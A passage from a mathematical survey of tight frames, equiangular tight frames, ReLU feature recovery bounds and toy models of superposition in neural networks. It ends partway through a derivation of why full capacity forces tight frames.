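**Simplices.** Subtracting the average of the standard basis vectors e_1, …, e_(d+1) from each of them gives d+1 vectors in the d-dimensional subspace where the coordinates sum to zero. Permuting the coordinates permutes these vectors, and the permutations act irreducibly on the subspace. To prove this, let x be any nonzero vector in the subspace. It must have two unequal coordinates, x_i and x_j. Subtracting the copy of x with these two coordinates exchanged leaves (x_i − x_j)(e_i − e_j), and further permutations turn this into multiples of every other difference e_k − e_l. These differences span the subspace, so the action is irreducible and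 the simplex is tight. When the vectors are scaled to unit length, the constant is A = (d+1)/d, which *Harmonic cubic homogeneous polynomials such that the norm-squared of the Hessian* (2019) derives from the same group. Permutations can also carry any pair of vertices to any other pair, so all the inner products are equal. Since the unit vectors sum to zero, each inner product is −1/d, and the simplex is an ETF.

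The eight vertices of the cube, scaled to unit length, are (±1, ±1, ±1)/√3. Changing the sign of any coordinate or permuting the coordinates leaves this set unchanged. If an invariant subspace contains a vector x with a nonzero first coordinate x_1, then it also contains x minus its mirror image, which is 2x_1e_1, and permutations give the other two axes. The symmetry group is therefore irreducible, and the frame is tight with A = 8/3. This symmetry does not keep the lines apart, because the vertices form four opposite pairs, each with inner product −1, so the coherence is 1, the largest possible value.

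Vale and Waldron use one argument to show that the vertices of each of the five Platonic solids form a tight frame. If the symmetry group of such a solid mapped a plane to itself, it would have to be one of the symmetry groups of a polygon, which it is not. They apply the same argument to the 60 vertices of a soccer ball, and *Topics on mathematical crystallography* extends the result to all thirteen Archimedean solids.

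### The square antiprism

Vale and Waldron also note the converse: if every nonzero orbit of a group is a tight frame, the group is irreducible. A reducible group can still have some tight orbits, but whether an orbit is tight depends on the starting vector.

For example, take a horizontal square above the origin and an equal one below it, and turn the upper square by 45°. The eight corners form a square antiprism. Suppose they are unit vectors at heights h and −h, where h now stands for a height and not an activation vector. The symmetries map the vertical axis to itself and the horizontal plane to itself, so they are not irreducible. Each vector has squared height h² and squared horizontal length 1 − h². The squares spread the horizontal part evenly over two dimensions, so S has eigenvalues

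4(1 − h²), 4(1 − h²) and 8h².

These are equal only when h² = 1/3. In general, if a group divides the space into parts on which it acts differently, an orbit is tight when its vectors have the same squared length per dimension in every part. Here that means (1 − h²)/2 = h². A chapter of Waldron's *An Introduction to Finite Tight Frames* (2017) covers such orbits and characterises all the tight ones.

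A set of vectors can look very regular, and even be the best solution of a natural problem, without having the height that tightness requires. The Thomson problem asks for the positions of n equal electric charges on a sphere that minimise the sum of 1/distance over all pairs. For eight charges, the best known arrangement is a square antiprism. With r² = 1 − h², the energy of an antiprism is

E = (2 + 4√2)/r + 8/√(4h² + (2 − √2)r²) + 8/√(4h² + (2 + √2)r²).

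The first term comes from pairs within a square and the other two from pairs in different squares. The electrostatic energy is lowest at h² ≈ 0.314, where it is 19.675, compared with 19.741 for the cube (own arithmetic). The eigenvalues of S at this minimum are about 2.74, 2.74 and 2.51, so the arrangement is only close to tight, while the cube is exactly tight.

The Thomson antiprism is very close to tight when measured by average interference. Its mean squared overlap is about 0.3 per cent above the floor, whereas eight random directions in three dimensions would average 40 per cent above it (own arithmetic). But the largest eigenvalue of S still exceeds the smallest by 9 per cent. Ivanov and colleagues include antiprisms in their classification of tight frames from toy networks, but an antiprism is not necessarily tight, so one has to check its height or its eigenvalues.

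Tightness also doesn't require symmetry. A cube consists of two horizontal squares at h² = 1/3, one directly above the other. Turning the upper square by any angle leaves its contribution to S unchanged, so every arrangement between the cube and the tight antiprism is tight, even those with much less symmetry than either. The largest absolute overlap falls from 1 for the cube to 0.805 for the antiprism, while the average squared overlap stays at its minimum of 5/21 (own arithmetic).

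### Which equiangular tight frames exist

An ETF has both the smallest average interference and the smallest coherence that the Welch bound allows, but none exists for most combinations of n and d. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) collects the known constructions and obstructions. The limits are much stricter for real vectors than for complex ones, and a network's weights provide real vectors.

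The simplest upper limit on n is d(d+1)/2. To prove it, we represent each direction w_i by the matrix w_iw_iᵀ. The inner product of two such matrices, treated as lists of entries, is (w_i·w_j)², which is 1 if i = j and μ² otherwise. The n×n table of these inner products is invertible when μ < 1, so the n matrices are linearly independent. They all lie in the space of symmetric d×d matrices, which has dimension d(d+1)/2.

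A second limit comes from the proof of Naimark's theorem, which adds n − d rows to a rescaled W to complete an orthogonal matrix. If the columns of W form an ETF, so do the columns of the added rows, rescaled to unit length. So n vectors can form an ETF in d dimensions only if n vectors can form one in n − d dimensions. This rules out an ETF of five vectors in three dimensions, because five vectors can't form one in the plane.

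There are also conditions involving whole numbers. Write G = I + μQ, where Q has zeros on the diagonal and ±1 elsewhere. Since G has the eigenvalue 0 with multiplicity n − d and the eigenvalue n/d with multiplicity d, Q has the two eigenvalues −1/μ and (n−d)/(dμ), with the same multiplicities. Substituting the Welch bound for μ gives their absolute values:

√(d(n−1)/(n−d)) and √((n−d)(n−1)/d).

Q has integer entries, so if −1/μ were irrational, 1/μ would have to be an eigenvalue with the same multiplicity, which is possible only if n = 2d. In all other cases both eigenvalues are rational, and therefore integers because Q is an integer matrix. Both must also be odd, except for orthonormal bases and simplices. When n = 2d, the conditions are instead that d is odd and 2d − 1 is a sum of two squares.

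These conditions leave few possibilities in low dimensions. The last column of this table, from Fickus and Mixon's tables and the complement rule, omits orthonormal bases and simplices:

| Dimension d | Limit d(d+1)/2 | Sizes n of real ETFs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 | 21 | 16 |
| 7 | 28 | 14, 28 |
| 8 | 36 | none |
| 9 | 45 | 18 |
| 10 | 55 | 16 |

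The six vectors in three dimensions point along the diagonals of an icosahedron, one from each pair of opposite vertices.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee existence. In the June 2016 version of Fickus and Mixon's table, 18 pairs (d, n) with d up to 50 and n > 2d pass the tests. Mathematicians had constructed ETFs for ten of them, ruled out three, and left five open. The largest allowed size, n = d(d+1)/2, occurs in dimensions 3, 7 and 23. The next dimension that passes the test is 47, but Makhnev proved that no such set of 1,128 vectors exists there. According to *Existence and nonexistence of spherical 5-designs of minimal type* (2025), the only ETFs with d(d+2)/3 vectors in d dimensions known in August 2025 were those with 16 vectors in 6 dimensions and 176 in 22.

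Many of these results come from graph theory. To turn a real ETF into a graph, we flip the signs of its vectors so that each has a positive inner product with the last one, then remove the last one. The remaining vectors are the points of the graph, and two are joined if their inner product is negative. This graph is strongly regular, meaning that every point has the same number of neighbours and the number of neighbours that two points share depends only on whether they are joined. Real ETFs correspond exactly to a certain class of strongly regular graphs. For the six diagonals of the icosahedron, the graph is a ring of five points.

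For complex vectors the corresponding limit is n ≤ d², and general obstructions are harder to find. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2026), in *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames*, prove that no complex ETF has a size strictly between d² − d + 1 and d². The argument originated from an internal model at OpenAI and adapts the link between real ETFs and graphs.

ETFs do exist in high dimensions. One infinite family of real ETFs, with load close to 2, has 4^(j+1) vectors in 2^j(2^(j+1) − 1) dimensions, such as 1,024 vectors in 496 dimensions. But most pairs of sizes fail the tests. The previous section compared 65,536 random directions in 1,024 dimensions with an ETF of the same size. No such real ETF exists, because √(1024·65535/64512) ≈ 32.25 is not an integer (own arithmetic). A network whose width and number of features do not satisfy these conditions cannot have an ETF as its complete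 set of feature directions.

### What replaces a missing ETF

When no ETF exists, one can still keep either of its two optimal properties. A set of n unit vectors with the smallest possible coherence is a Grassmannian frame. Fickus and Mixon point out that one exists for every n and d, because coherence is a continuous function on a compact set and therefore attains its minimum. Grassmannian frames are generally very hard to identify, and they need not be tight, as in the previous section's example of five vectors in three dimensions.

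Tight frames of n unit vectors exist whenever n ≥ d, so the alternative is to keep the tightness and let the overlaps differ. Waldron recalls that fifteen years before his book, few people knew that equal-length tight frames could have more than d vectors, but such frames turned out to be common.

Some of these frames are close to equiangular, with just two different inner products. Every real ETF can be turned into such a frame. Fickus and colleagues describe the construction, which involves choosing one vector, flipping the others where necessary so that they all have a positive inner product with it, projecting them onto the subspace perpendicular to it, and rescaling them to unit length. The resulting n − 1 unit vectors in d − 1 dimensions form a tight frame and sum to zero. Applied to the six diagonals of the icosahedron, the construction gives the regular pentagon, which is both tight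 and has the lowest possible coherence for five vectors in the plane.

### Unequal lengths

Feature directions in a network can have different lengths, and then even a tight frame may be impossible. Let T = Σ‖w_i‖² be the total squared length. If the frame is tight, its constant is A = T/d and the leverage of feature i is ‖w_i‖²/A. Since leverage is at most 1,

‖w_i‖² ≤ T/d for every i.

In *Physical laws governing finite tight frames*, Casazza, Fickus and colleagues (2003) treated a frame's vectors as a mechanical system to derive what is now known as the fundamental inequality, which all finite tight frames must satisfy.

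The condition is also sufficient, which follows from a more general theorem. *Frame completions with prescribed norms* (Massey, Rios and Stojanoff, 2016) states the theorem for complex vectors, but it also holds for real ones. A frame with given squared lengths and given eigenvalues of S exists exactly when the two lists have the same total and, for each k up to d, the k largest squared lengths add up to no more than the k largest eigenvalues. For a tight frame, every eigenvalue is T/d. If the largest squared length is at most T/d, the k largest add up to at most kT/d, so all the other conditions follow.

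If a vector is too long, it is perpendicular to all the others in the arrangement with the smallest frame potential. The same test then applies to the other vectors in the remaining d − 1 dimensions, where another vector may be too long. Once the longest remaining vector passes the test, the vectors that are left form a tight frame for the remaining space.

Four vectors in the plane with squared lengths 4, 1, 1 and 1 have T/d = 7/2, which is less than 4, so they cannot be tight. Let w_1 be the long vector. Then

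w_1·Sw_1/‖w_1‖² = 4 + Σ_{j>1} (w_1·w_j)²/4,

so the largest eigenvalue λ of S is at least 4. The frame potential is λ² + (7 − λ)², which for λ ≥ 4 is smallest at λ = 4. At that value all the overlaps with w_1 must be zero, so the three short vectors lie on the perpendicular line. The eigenvalues are 4 and 3 and the frame potential is 25, compared with 24.5 for a tight frame of the same total squared length (own arithmetic).

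One way to see the transition is to start with equal lengths and let one vector grow. Put the growing vector on the horizontal axis, one short unit vector on the vertical axis, and the other two short ones at equal angles on either side of it:

| Squared length of the long vector | Eigenvalues of S | Angle of the outer short vectors from the vertical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 45° |
| 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 30° |
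| 3 | 3, 3 | 0° |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 0° |

As long as the growing vector's squared length is at most 3, the two eigenvalues can be kept equal by turning the short vectors towards the vertical (own arithmetic). At 3 the short vectors are all vertical, and beyond that no arrangement of them keeps the eigenvalues equal.

Minimizing the frame potential can make short features impossible to tell apart. With squared lengths 4, 1, 1 and 1, the three short features lie on one line, which has only two directions, so at least two of them must coincide. Rotating two of the short vectors 30° away from the third, one to each side, makes all four directions distinct but raises the sum of squared overlaps, counted over ordered pairs, from 6 to 7.5 (own arithmetic).

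With the lengths fixed, every local minimum of the frame potential is again a global minimum, even when no tight frame exists. Massey and colleagues credit this result to earlier work and extend it to problems where some vectors are fixed and only the added ones can move. The frame potential is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S, but the same arrangements minimise the sum of any convex function of those eigenvalues, including Σ1/λ_k, which measures how strongly reconstruction amplifies noise.

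## Recovering active features through a ReLU: what is proved

The average squared overlap and the coherence depend only on the sizes of the overlaps. But a ReLU removes only negative false signals, so the number of features that can be active at once before a ReLU readout makes errors also depends on the overlaps' signs.

### Finding which features are active

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the readout

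x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is a list of n zeros and ones, with a one for each active feature. The support of x is the set of active features. Each feature is still read with its own direction, but the bias b adds a constant b_i to the i-th inner product before the ReLU. The readout recovers the support if x̂ is positive for every active feature and zero for every inactive one.

Elhage and colleagues trained the same readout to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average, which is a different goal from recovering the support. With red and green active in the colour triangle and no bias, x̂ is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The support is right, but the squared error is 1/2. Doubling the output would correct this error, but a single active colour, which the readout already recovers exactly, would then come out as 2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only the strengths 0 and 1 because interference could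 hide a feature with a very small strength. They regard support recovery as a first step because in the theory of sparse signals, results on recovering the support also came before results on recovering the strengths.

This readout is an old algorithm from that theory. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) points out that ReLU(z − β) is the same function as soft nonnegative thresholding, which subtracts β from a number and replaces a negative result with zero. A layer with bias −β therefore performs one round of thresholding on the inner products.

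### Overlaps with a sign

Only positive overlaps can make an inactive feature look active, so when one feature is active, recovery depends on the largest signed overlap. The Welch bound gives a lower bound on the largest absolute overlap, but not on the largest signed overlap.

Rankin found the corresponding limits in 1955. The largest signed overlap among n unit vectors in d dimensions is at least −1/(n−1), and it is at least 0 when n ≥ d+2 (as stated by Cox, King and colleagues, 2020, in *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric*).

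The first bound follows from the squared length of the sum of the vectors. This equals n plus the sum of the n(n−1) overlaps, and it can't be negative, so the average overlap is at least −1/(n−1). For the second, suppose that all overlaps are negative, let u be one of the vectors, and project the others onto the subspace perpendicular to u. The overlap of two projected vectors is w_i·w_j − (w_i·u)(w_j·u). This is still negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. After d − 1 such projections, n − d + 1 vectors remain on a line, and any two of them point in opposite directions. At most two vectors on a line can satisfy this, so n ≤ d+1.

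Simplices reach the first bound. According to *Constructions and properties of optimally spread subspace packings* (2018), the second can be reached for every n from d+2 to 2d, and at n = 2d only an orthonormal basis together with the negatives of its vectors reaches it. These 2d vectors form d antipodal pairs, so their coherence is 1, the worst possible value. Yet with one feature active and no bias, the ReLU readout makes no error. Before the ReLU, the readout is 1 for the active feature, −1 for its opposite, and 0 for all the others, and the ReLU changes the −1 to 0.

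The ReLU readout fails when both features of a pair are active, because their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as if neither were present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single pair in one dimension, with each feature active independently with probability p. The failure then has probability p², so for rare features the ReLU readout explains almost all of the variance in each one, while the best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are.

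For n strictly between d+1 and 2d, Cox and colleagues show that every set reaching the second bound splits into perpendicular groups. At least n − d of these groups contain one more vector than the number of dimensions they span, and any vectors left over are linearly independent. With five vectors in three dimensions, there are two kinds of such sets. One is the earlier example of rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, and the other is an octahedron with one vertex missing. Neither is tight, so minimizing positive interference does not require a tight frame, although it does produce perpendicular groups like those Ivanov and colleagues describe in toy networks.

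### The pentagon with two active features

Beyond 2d features some overlap must be positive, and the readout needs a negative bias. For five vectors in the plane, the regular pentagon, with overlaps of 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 otherwise, keeps the largest signed overlap as small as possible. A bias of −0.309 for every feature is just enough to silence the neighbours of a single active feature. With the features numbered around the circle, the outputs are as follows (own arithmetic):

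| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single active feature. It also recovers two active neighbours, which raise each other's readings. When two active features are not neighbours, the readout misses both and returns the feature between them. For example, if features 1 and 3 are active, each reads 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which is below the threshold, while feature 2 receives 0.309 from each and reads 0.618.

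No other bias fixes this. To keep feature 2's output at zero when features 1 and 3 are active, b_2 must be at most −0.618. But when features 2 and 4 are active together, feature 2's value before the bias is only 0.191, so b_2 must be above −0.191 for its output to be positive.

If strengths can only be 0 or 1 and at most two features are active, the activation vector h still determines which ones they are. The vector w_1 + w_3 equals 0.618·w_2, so it points in the direction of feature 2 but is shorter than feature 2 at full strength. All 16 supports with at most two features give different points in the plane, so a decoder that compared h with a list of these points would make no mistakes (own arithmetic). If strengths could take any positive value, features 1 and 3 at strength 1 would be indistinguishable from feature 2 at strength 0.618, and a decoder that picks the sparsest explanation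 would choose feature 2 even when features 1 and 3 were the active ones.

### An exact test for the worst case

The argument about b_2 works for any W. Let k(W) be the largest k for which some bias recovers every support of at most k features. For feature i, let P_i(k) be the sum of its k largest positive overlaps, and let N_i(k) be the sum of its k largest negative overlaps, taken without their signs. If feature i is inactive, the false signal can be as large as P_i(k). If it is active, up to k − 1 others can be active with it, and its readout can fall to ‖w_i‖² − N_i(k−1). A suitable b_i exists exactly when there is a gap between these two values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore obtain a necessary and sufficient condition for k ≤ k(W):

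P_i(k) + N_i(k−1) < ‖w_i‖² for every i.

One can check this by sorting each row of the Gram matrix. For the pentagon, k = 1 gives 0.309 and passes, while k = 2 gives 0.618 + 0.809 = 1.427 and fails.

All the sets in the next table are tight frames of unit vectors in the plane (own arithmetic):

| Set | Coherence | Largest signed overlap | k(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Two antipodal pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
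| Two copies of a basis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |
| Basis and triangle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two sets of four vectors have the same squared overlaps and the same frame operator, 2·I. They differ only in the signs of two vectors, but any single feature can be recovered with one set, while some features can't be separated with the other.

Signs matter less when more features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues define k′(W) as the largest k for which the k − 1 largest absolute overlaps of every feature add up to less than ‖w_i‖². This quantity ignores signs, and they prove that

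⌊k′(W)/2⌋ ≤ k(W) ≤ k′(W),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. So the most that favourable signs can do is roughly double the number of active features. Sets with no positive overlaps get the full benefit. A simplex in d dimensions has k(W) = k′(W) = d, so the readout can handle any support except the one with all d + 1 features.

### Equiangular tight frames and random matrices

Every absolute overlap in an ETF is μ, so k′(W) is 1/μ rounded up. For real ETFs with n > d+1, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that k(W) equals half of k′(W), rounded down. Since 1/μ = √(d(n−1)/(n−d)), the readout can handle on the order of √d active features in the worst case. The ETF of 1,024 vectors in 496 dimensions has 1/μ = 31, so the readout recovers every support of up to 15 features and fails on some support of 16 (own arithmetic).

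The factor of one half depends on the signs in the Gram matrix. Changing w_i to −w_i leaves an ETF equiangular and tight, so one might hope to flip vectors until most overlaps are negative, as in a simplex. The theorem rules this out. If even one feature has at least k positive and k − 1 negative overlaps, the left side of the test for that feature is (2k−1)μ, and k can't exceed the smaller value. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that for every real ETF with n > d+1, at most one row of G has fewer than

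½(n/2 − 2 − |n/d − 2|/(2μ))

overlaps of its rarer sign. They describe the signs as relatively balanced, though the guaranteed share of the rarer sign is only about a quarter when n is close to 2d. In the example with 1,024 vectors, all features but at most one have at least 255 overlaps of each sign out of 1,023. To show that supports of 16 can fail, 16 positive and 15 negative ones are enough (own arithmetic).

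The proof uses the link between real ETFs and strongly regular graphs. If we flip vectors until all overlaps in row i are positive, every other row has the same number of negative overlaps. This number is determined by n and d and is never close to 0 or n. After the flips, the sign of entry l in row j is the product of the original signs of w_i·w_j, w_i·w_l and w_j·w_l. If rows i and j were both lopsided before the flips, this product is the same for every l outside the two small sets of exceptions. Almost all or almost none of the overlaps in row j would then be negative, which contradicts the required number.

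Random directions do somewhat worse. For a matrix W with independent standard normal entries and n ≥ d ≥ 100, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with probability at least 90 per cent

⌊½√(d/log(40n²))⌋ ≤ k′(W) ≤ ⌈(3/2)√(5d)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Any support of up to order √(d/log n) features is then recoverable. To see why, divide the overlaps of feature i by ‖w_i‖. The results are standard normal numbers, which must add up to ‖w_i‖ ≈ √d to cause an error. Even the largest of them are only of order √log n, so it takes about √(d/log n) of them to reach √d. For the upper bound, half of the absolute values exceed 0.67, so a small multiple of √d of them is always enough.

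The theorem's constants leave a wide gap between its lower and upper bounds. For the earlier example of 65,536 directions in 1,024 dimensions, k′(W) lies between 3 and 108. A direct estimate for random unit vectors gives a k(W) of 3 or 4, whereas an ETF of this size would have 16 if it existed (own arithmetic). The ETF would do better in the worst case because it has no large overlaps.

### The coherence guarantee of compressed sensing

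The best-known guarantee of compressed sensing for recovering a sparse x from h = Wx involves only the coherence. If x has fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

nonzero entries, it is the sparsest list that produces h, and practical algorithms find it. Papyan and colleagues trace the result to several papers, including Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, and Tropp, in *Greed is Good*. One of the algorithms is basis pursuit, which chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that produce h. Another is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks directions one at a time.

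The classical condition is equivalent to (2k−1)μ < 1. For unit vectors, the left side of the ReLU test is at most (2k−1)μ, so the classical condition is also sufficient for the ReLU readout. For real ETFs with n > d+1, the two thresholds coincide, and the coherence guarantee also gives 15 active features in 496 dimensions.

The classical guarantee, however, covers recovery of the strengths as well as the support, and it allows strengths of any size and either sign. Thresholding has weaker guarantees, which depend on the ratio between the smallest and largest strengths, as Papyan and colleagues note. With strengths of 0 and 1, all the active features are equally strong, so this is not a problem. Excluding negative strengths can even let the ReLU readout work beyond the classical limit. With antipodal pairs, for example, strength 1 on one feature and −1 on its opposite give the same h, so the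 coherence guarantee does not cover even one active feature. The ReLU readout still recovers any single feature.

Basis pursuit, which searches for a sparse explanation, can also recover far more active features than the coherence bound guarantees. Shi and colleagues report that for suitable matrices, including random ones, the width it needs grows only like k·log(n/k). They contrast this with a result by Garg and colleagues, who showed that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost like k² to read every combination of k active features accurately. The ReLU readout on ETFs removes much of the interference, but it thresholds only once, and in the worst case its width must also grow quadratically in k, since its k(W) is of order √d.

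### Supports chosen at random

The worst case requires the active features to be exactly those that interfere most with some other feature. In the second model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues study, each feature is active independently with probability p, so the expected number of active features is pn. They choose the bias

b_i = −½‖w_i‖² − p Σ_{j≠i} w_i·w_j,

which subtracts the average interference and puts the threshold halfway between the inactive and the active value. Let α be the smallest squared length of a feature direction, μ the largest absolute overlap and λ the largest eigenvalue of S. The readout recovers the support with probability at least 1 − ε if

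p ≤ (1/λ)·(α/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6).

The interference left on feature i after the bias is applied is a sum of independent terms with mean zero. Its variance is at most p Σ_j (w_i·w_j)² = p·w_i·Sw_i ≤ pλ‖w_i‖², and no single term exceeds μ. Bernstein's inequality bounds the chance that such a sum is large, and therefore the probability of an error at feature i. Adding these bounds over all n features gives the theorem. With a stricter limit on p, the same argument shows that twice the readout's output is within a chosen distance δ of the true strength for every feature at once.

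Tightness helps here because tight frames have the smallest λ of all sets of n unit vectors. A tight frame of unit vectors with coherence well below 1/log n can then handle an expected number of active features up to order d/log n, far more than √d when d is large. If the directions also sum to zero, b_i equals −½ + p for every feature, which resembles the nearly uniform negative biases of trained toy models. The signs of the overlaps no longer matter, since only their squares enter the variance.

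The frame only has to be nearly tight. At load 64, the largest eigenvalue of S for random directions is about 27 per cent above the average, which lowers the permitted p by about a fifth (own arithmetic). The condition on μ is harder to meet. For 65,536 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.19, which makes the right side negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If we treat the interference as normally distributed, the readout still recovers nine randomly chosen active features more than 99 per cent of the time, though it can handle only 3 or 4 active features in the worst case (own arithmetic).

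Even for an ETF, the random-support bound's better growth rate is an advantage only at large sizes. With 1,024 vectors in 496 dimensions and an error probability of 1 per cent, the theorem covers an expected 2.4 active features, while the worst-case result covers every set of 15 active features. At load 2, the random-support bound overtakes the worst-case one at roughly 10,000 dimensions (own arithmetic).

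All of these theorems take W as given and read the features with Wᵀ. They show that certain matrices would let a network recover its active features. Apart from the exact tests, they give sufficient conditions, so a network could also recover its features with directions that the theorems don't cover. They also don't show that training leads to tight frames or low coherence. Whether it does depends on the loss, and a squared-error loss also penalises wrong feature strengths when the set of active features is right.

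## Toy models of superposition and the tight-frame theorem

The recovery theorems take W as given. Elhage and colleagues studied which W a network learns by training networks small enough to inspect every feature direction. Each network compresses a list x of n feature strengths into a vector h = Wx with d entries, and is trained to reconstruct x using the ReLU readout from the previous section, x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Because the researchers generate x themselves, they know n and which direction belongs to which feature.

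### The experiment with uniform features

In the artificial data, each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. An active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive one has strength 0. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

Σ_i I_i (x_i − x̂_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. An early run had 20 features, five dimensions and importances that fell by 30 per cent from each feature to the next. With dense features (p = 1), the network learned the five most important features and ignored the rest. With sparser features it added less important ones in overlapping directions, at first as antipodal pairs. The same network without the ReLU learned only the top five at every sparsity.

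Elhage and colleagues then made all features equally important and equally sparse, with n = 400 and d = 30. They report that n doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than d, and that doubling d doubles the number of features learned. They estimated that number as Σ‖w_i‖², because ‖w_i‖² is close to 1 for a learned feature and close to 0 for an ignored one. Dividing d by this sum gives the number of dimensions per learned feature. This ratio falls as the features become sparser, but it levels off at 1 and again at 1/2, where the features form antipodal pairs and each pair shares one dimension.

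For two equally important features and one dimension, we can calculate when representing both features gives a lower loss than representing only one. If the network uses the dimension for feature 1 and always outputs the average for feature 2, its expected loss is the variance of x_2, which is p/3 − p²/4. If it represents both with w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1 and no bias, it makes an error only when both features are active. The output for the stronger feature is then too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker one is zero. The loss on these inputs is twice the square of the smaller strength, so the expected loss over all inputs is p²/3. Representing both features is better whenever p is below 4/7 (own arithmetic).

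The geometry of larger sets also follows from the loss. For very sparse features, an input that isn't empty usually has just one active feature. Suppose this is feature i at strength x, all learned features have length 1, and the bias is zero. Every other feature j should read zero but reads ReLU(x w_i·w_j). Squaring these errors and averaging over x gives a multiple of

Σ_{i≠j} max(0, w_i·w_j)².

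This is the frame potential without its diagonal terms or negative overlaps. Elhage and colleagues compare minimising it to the Thomson problem of arranging charges on a sphere, but with an unusual energy function. By Rankin's bound, a network can store the most features without interference from a single active feature by placing them in antipodal pairs. This may be why trained networks keep these pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

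### What the plateaus correspond to

The ratio of dimensions to learned features is an average. To see what part of a dimension each feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined the fractional dimensionality

D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

The sum includes j = i, so a feature perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/2, and an ignored feature has D_i = 0. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity and note that, for independent features of equal variance, it is also the squared correlation between x_i and the raw readout (WᵀWx)_i. "Capacity" has other meanings too, and Shi and colleagues distinguish seven in the literature on superposition.

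When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature at every sparsity, the points gathered on a few horizontal lines, at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. Tight frames give exactly these values. The denominator of D_i is w_i·Sw_i. For n unit vectors that form a tight frame in d dimensions, S = (n/d)·I, so the denominator is n/d and

D_i = d/n.

If a group of features is perpendicular to all the others, the others add nothing to the denominator, and the formula holds with the group's own numbers of vectors and dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues match the plateaus to groups in this way:

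| Plateau | Arrangement | Vectors | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | square antiprism | 8 | 3 |

The vectors need not have length 1, since multiplying a whole group by a constant leaves D_i unchanged. This matters for the pentagon because Elhage and colleagues found that networks give its features a slightly negative bias, which cuts off the positive interference between neighbours, and adjust the vectors' lengths to compensate.

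All these shapes fit in three dimensions or fewer, although the network had 30. Elhage and colleagues explain this by a construction called the tegum product, which places two polytopes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, the Thomson solution for five charges is a triangle with a point above and a point below, the same arrangement as rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in earlier sections. The three features in the triangle each have dimensionality 2/3 and the other two each have 1/2, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. In the plot, points at 2/3 and 1/2 occur together, and there is no line at 3/5, where all five features would lie if they had equal shares. A 30-dimensional solution may likewise be a product of many small ones. Features in different factors never interfere, which limits how many false signals can add up on one feature.

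A value of D_i gives only the ratio of dimensions to vectors. The six diagonals of the icosahedron form an ETF in three dimensions, so they have D_i = 1/2, as do three antipodal pairs in the same space. Whatever signs the six diagonal vectors are given, at least five of their fifteen pairs overlap positively, while the antipodal arrangement has no positive overlaps (own arithmetic). The loss can therefore differ between the two arrangements even though D_i is the same. Elhage and colleagues identified the antipodal pairs by inspecting the vectors' directions.

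Random feature directions would not produce the plateaus. For random unit directions, the expected denominator is 1 + (n−1)/d, so D_i is about d/(n+d−1). With 30 dimensions, this is 0.34 for 60 learned features, well below 1/2, and 0.29 for 75, well below the pentagon's 0.40 (own arithmetic). Random directions of equal length would also give one blurred band at each sparsity instead of several sharp lines. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it is partly specific to their toy model.

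### Why full capacity forces tight frames

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the D_i seem to add up to d when features are packed efficiently. Ivanov and colleagues derived the geometry that follows when the sum is exactly d.

Assume that W has rank d, and leave out any features with w_i = 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to S^(1/2)w_i and S^(−1/2)w_i,

‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_i·Sw_i)(w_i·S⁻¹w_i).

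The last factor is the leverage h_i, so dividing by w_i·Sw_i gives D_i ≤ h_i. If we read feature i with its own direction at unit gain, the squared interference from the other features sums to 1/D_i − 1. This is at least 1/h_i − 1, the sum for the best linear readout.

The leverages add up to d, and therefore ΣD_i ≤ d. For a W of lower rank, the rank takes the place of d.

Now suppose that ΣD_i = d. Then no D_i can be less than h_i, so D_i = h_i for every i. Equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality requires S^(1/2)w_i = cS^(−1/2)w_i for some number c. Multiplying by S^(1/2) gives Sw_i = cw_i, so every feature direction is an eigenvector of S.

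Since S is symmetric, features with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. Take all the features that share an eigenvalue λ, and let v be any vector in their span. The remaining features are perpendicular to v and contribute nothing to Sv. Hence, with the sum running over the group alone,

Σ_j (v·w_j) w_j = Sv = λv,

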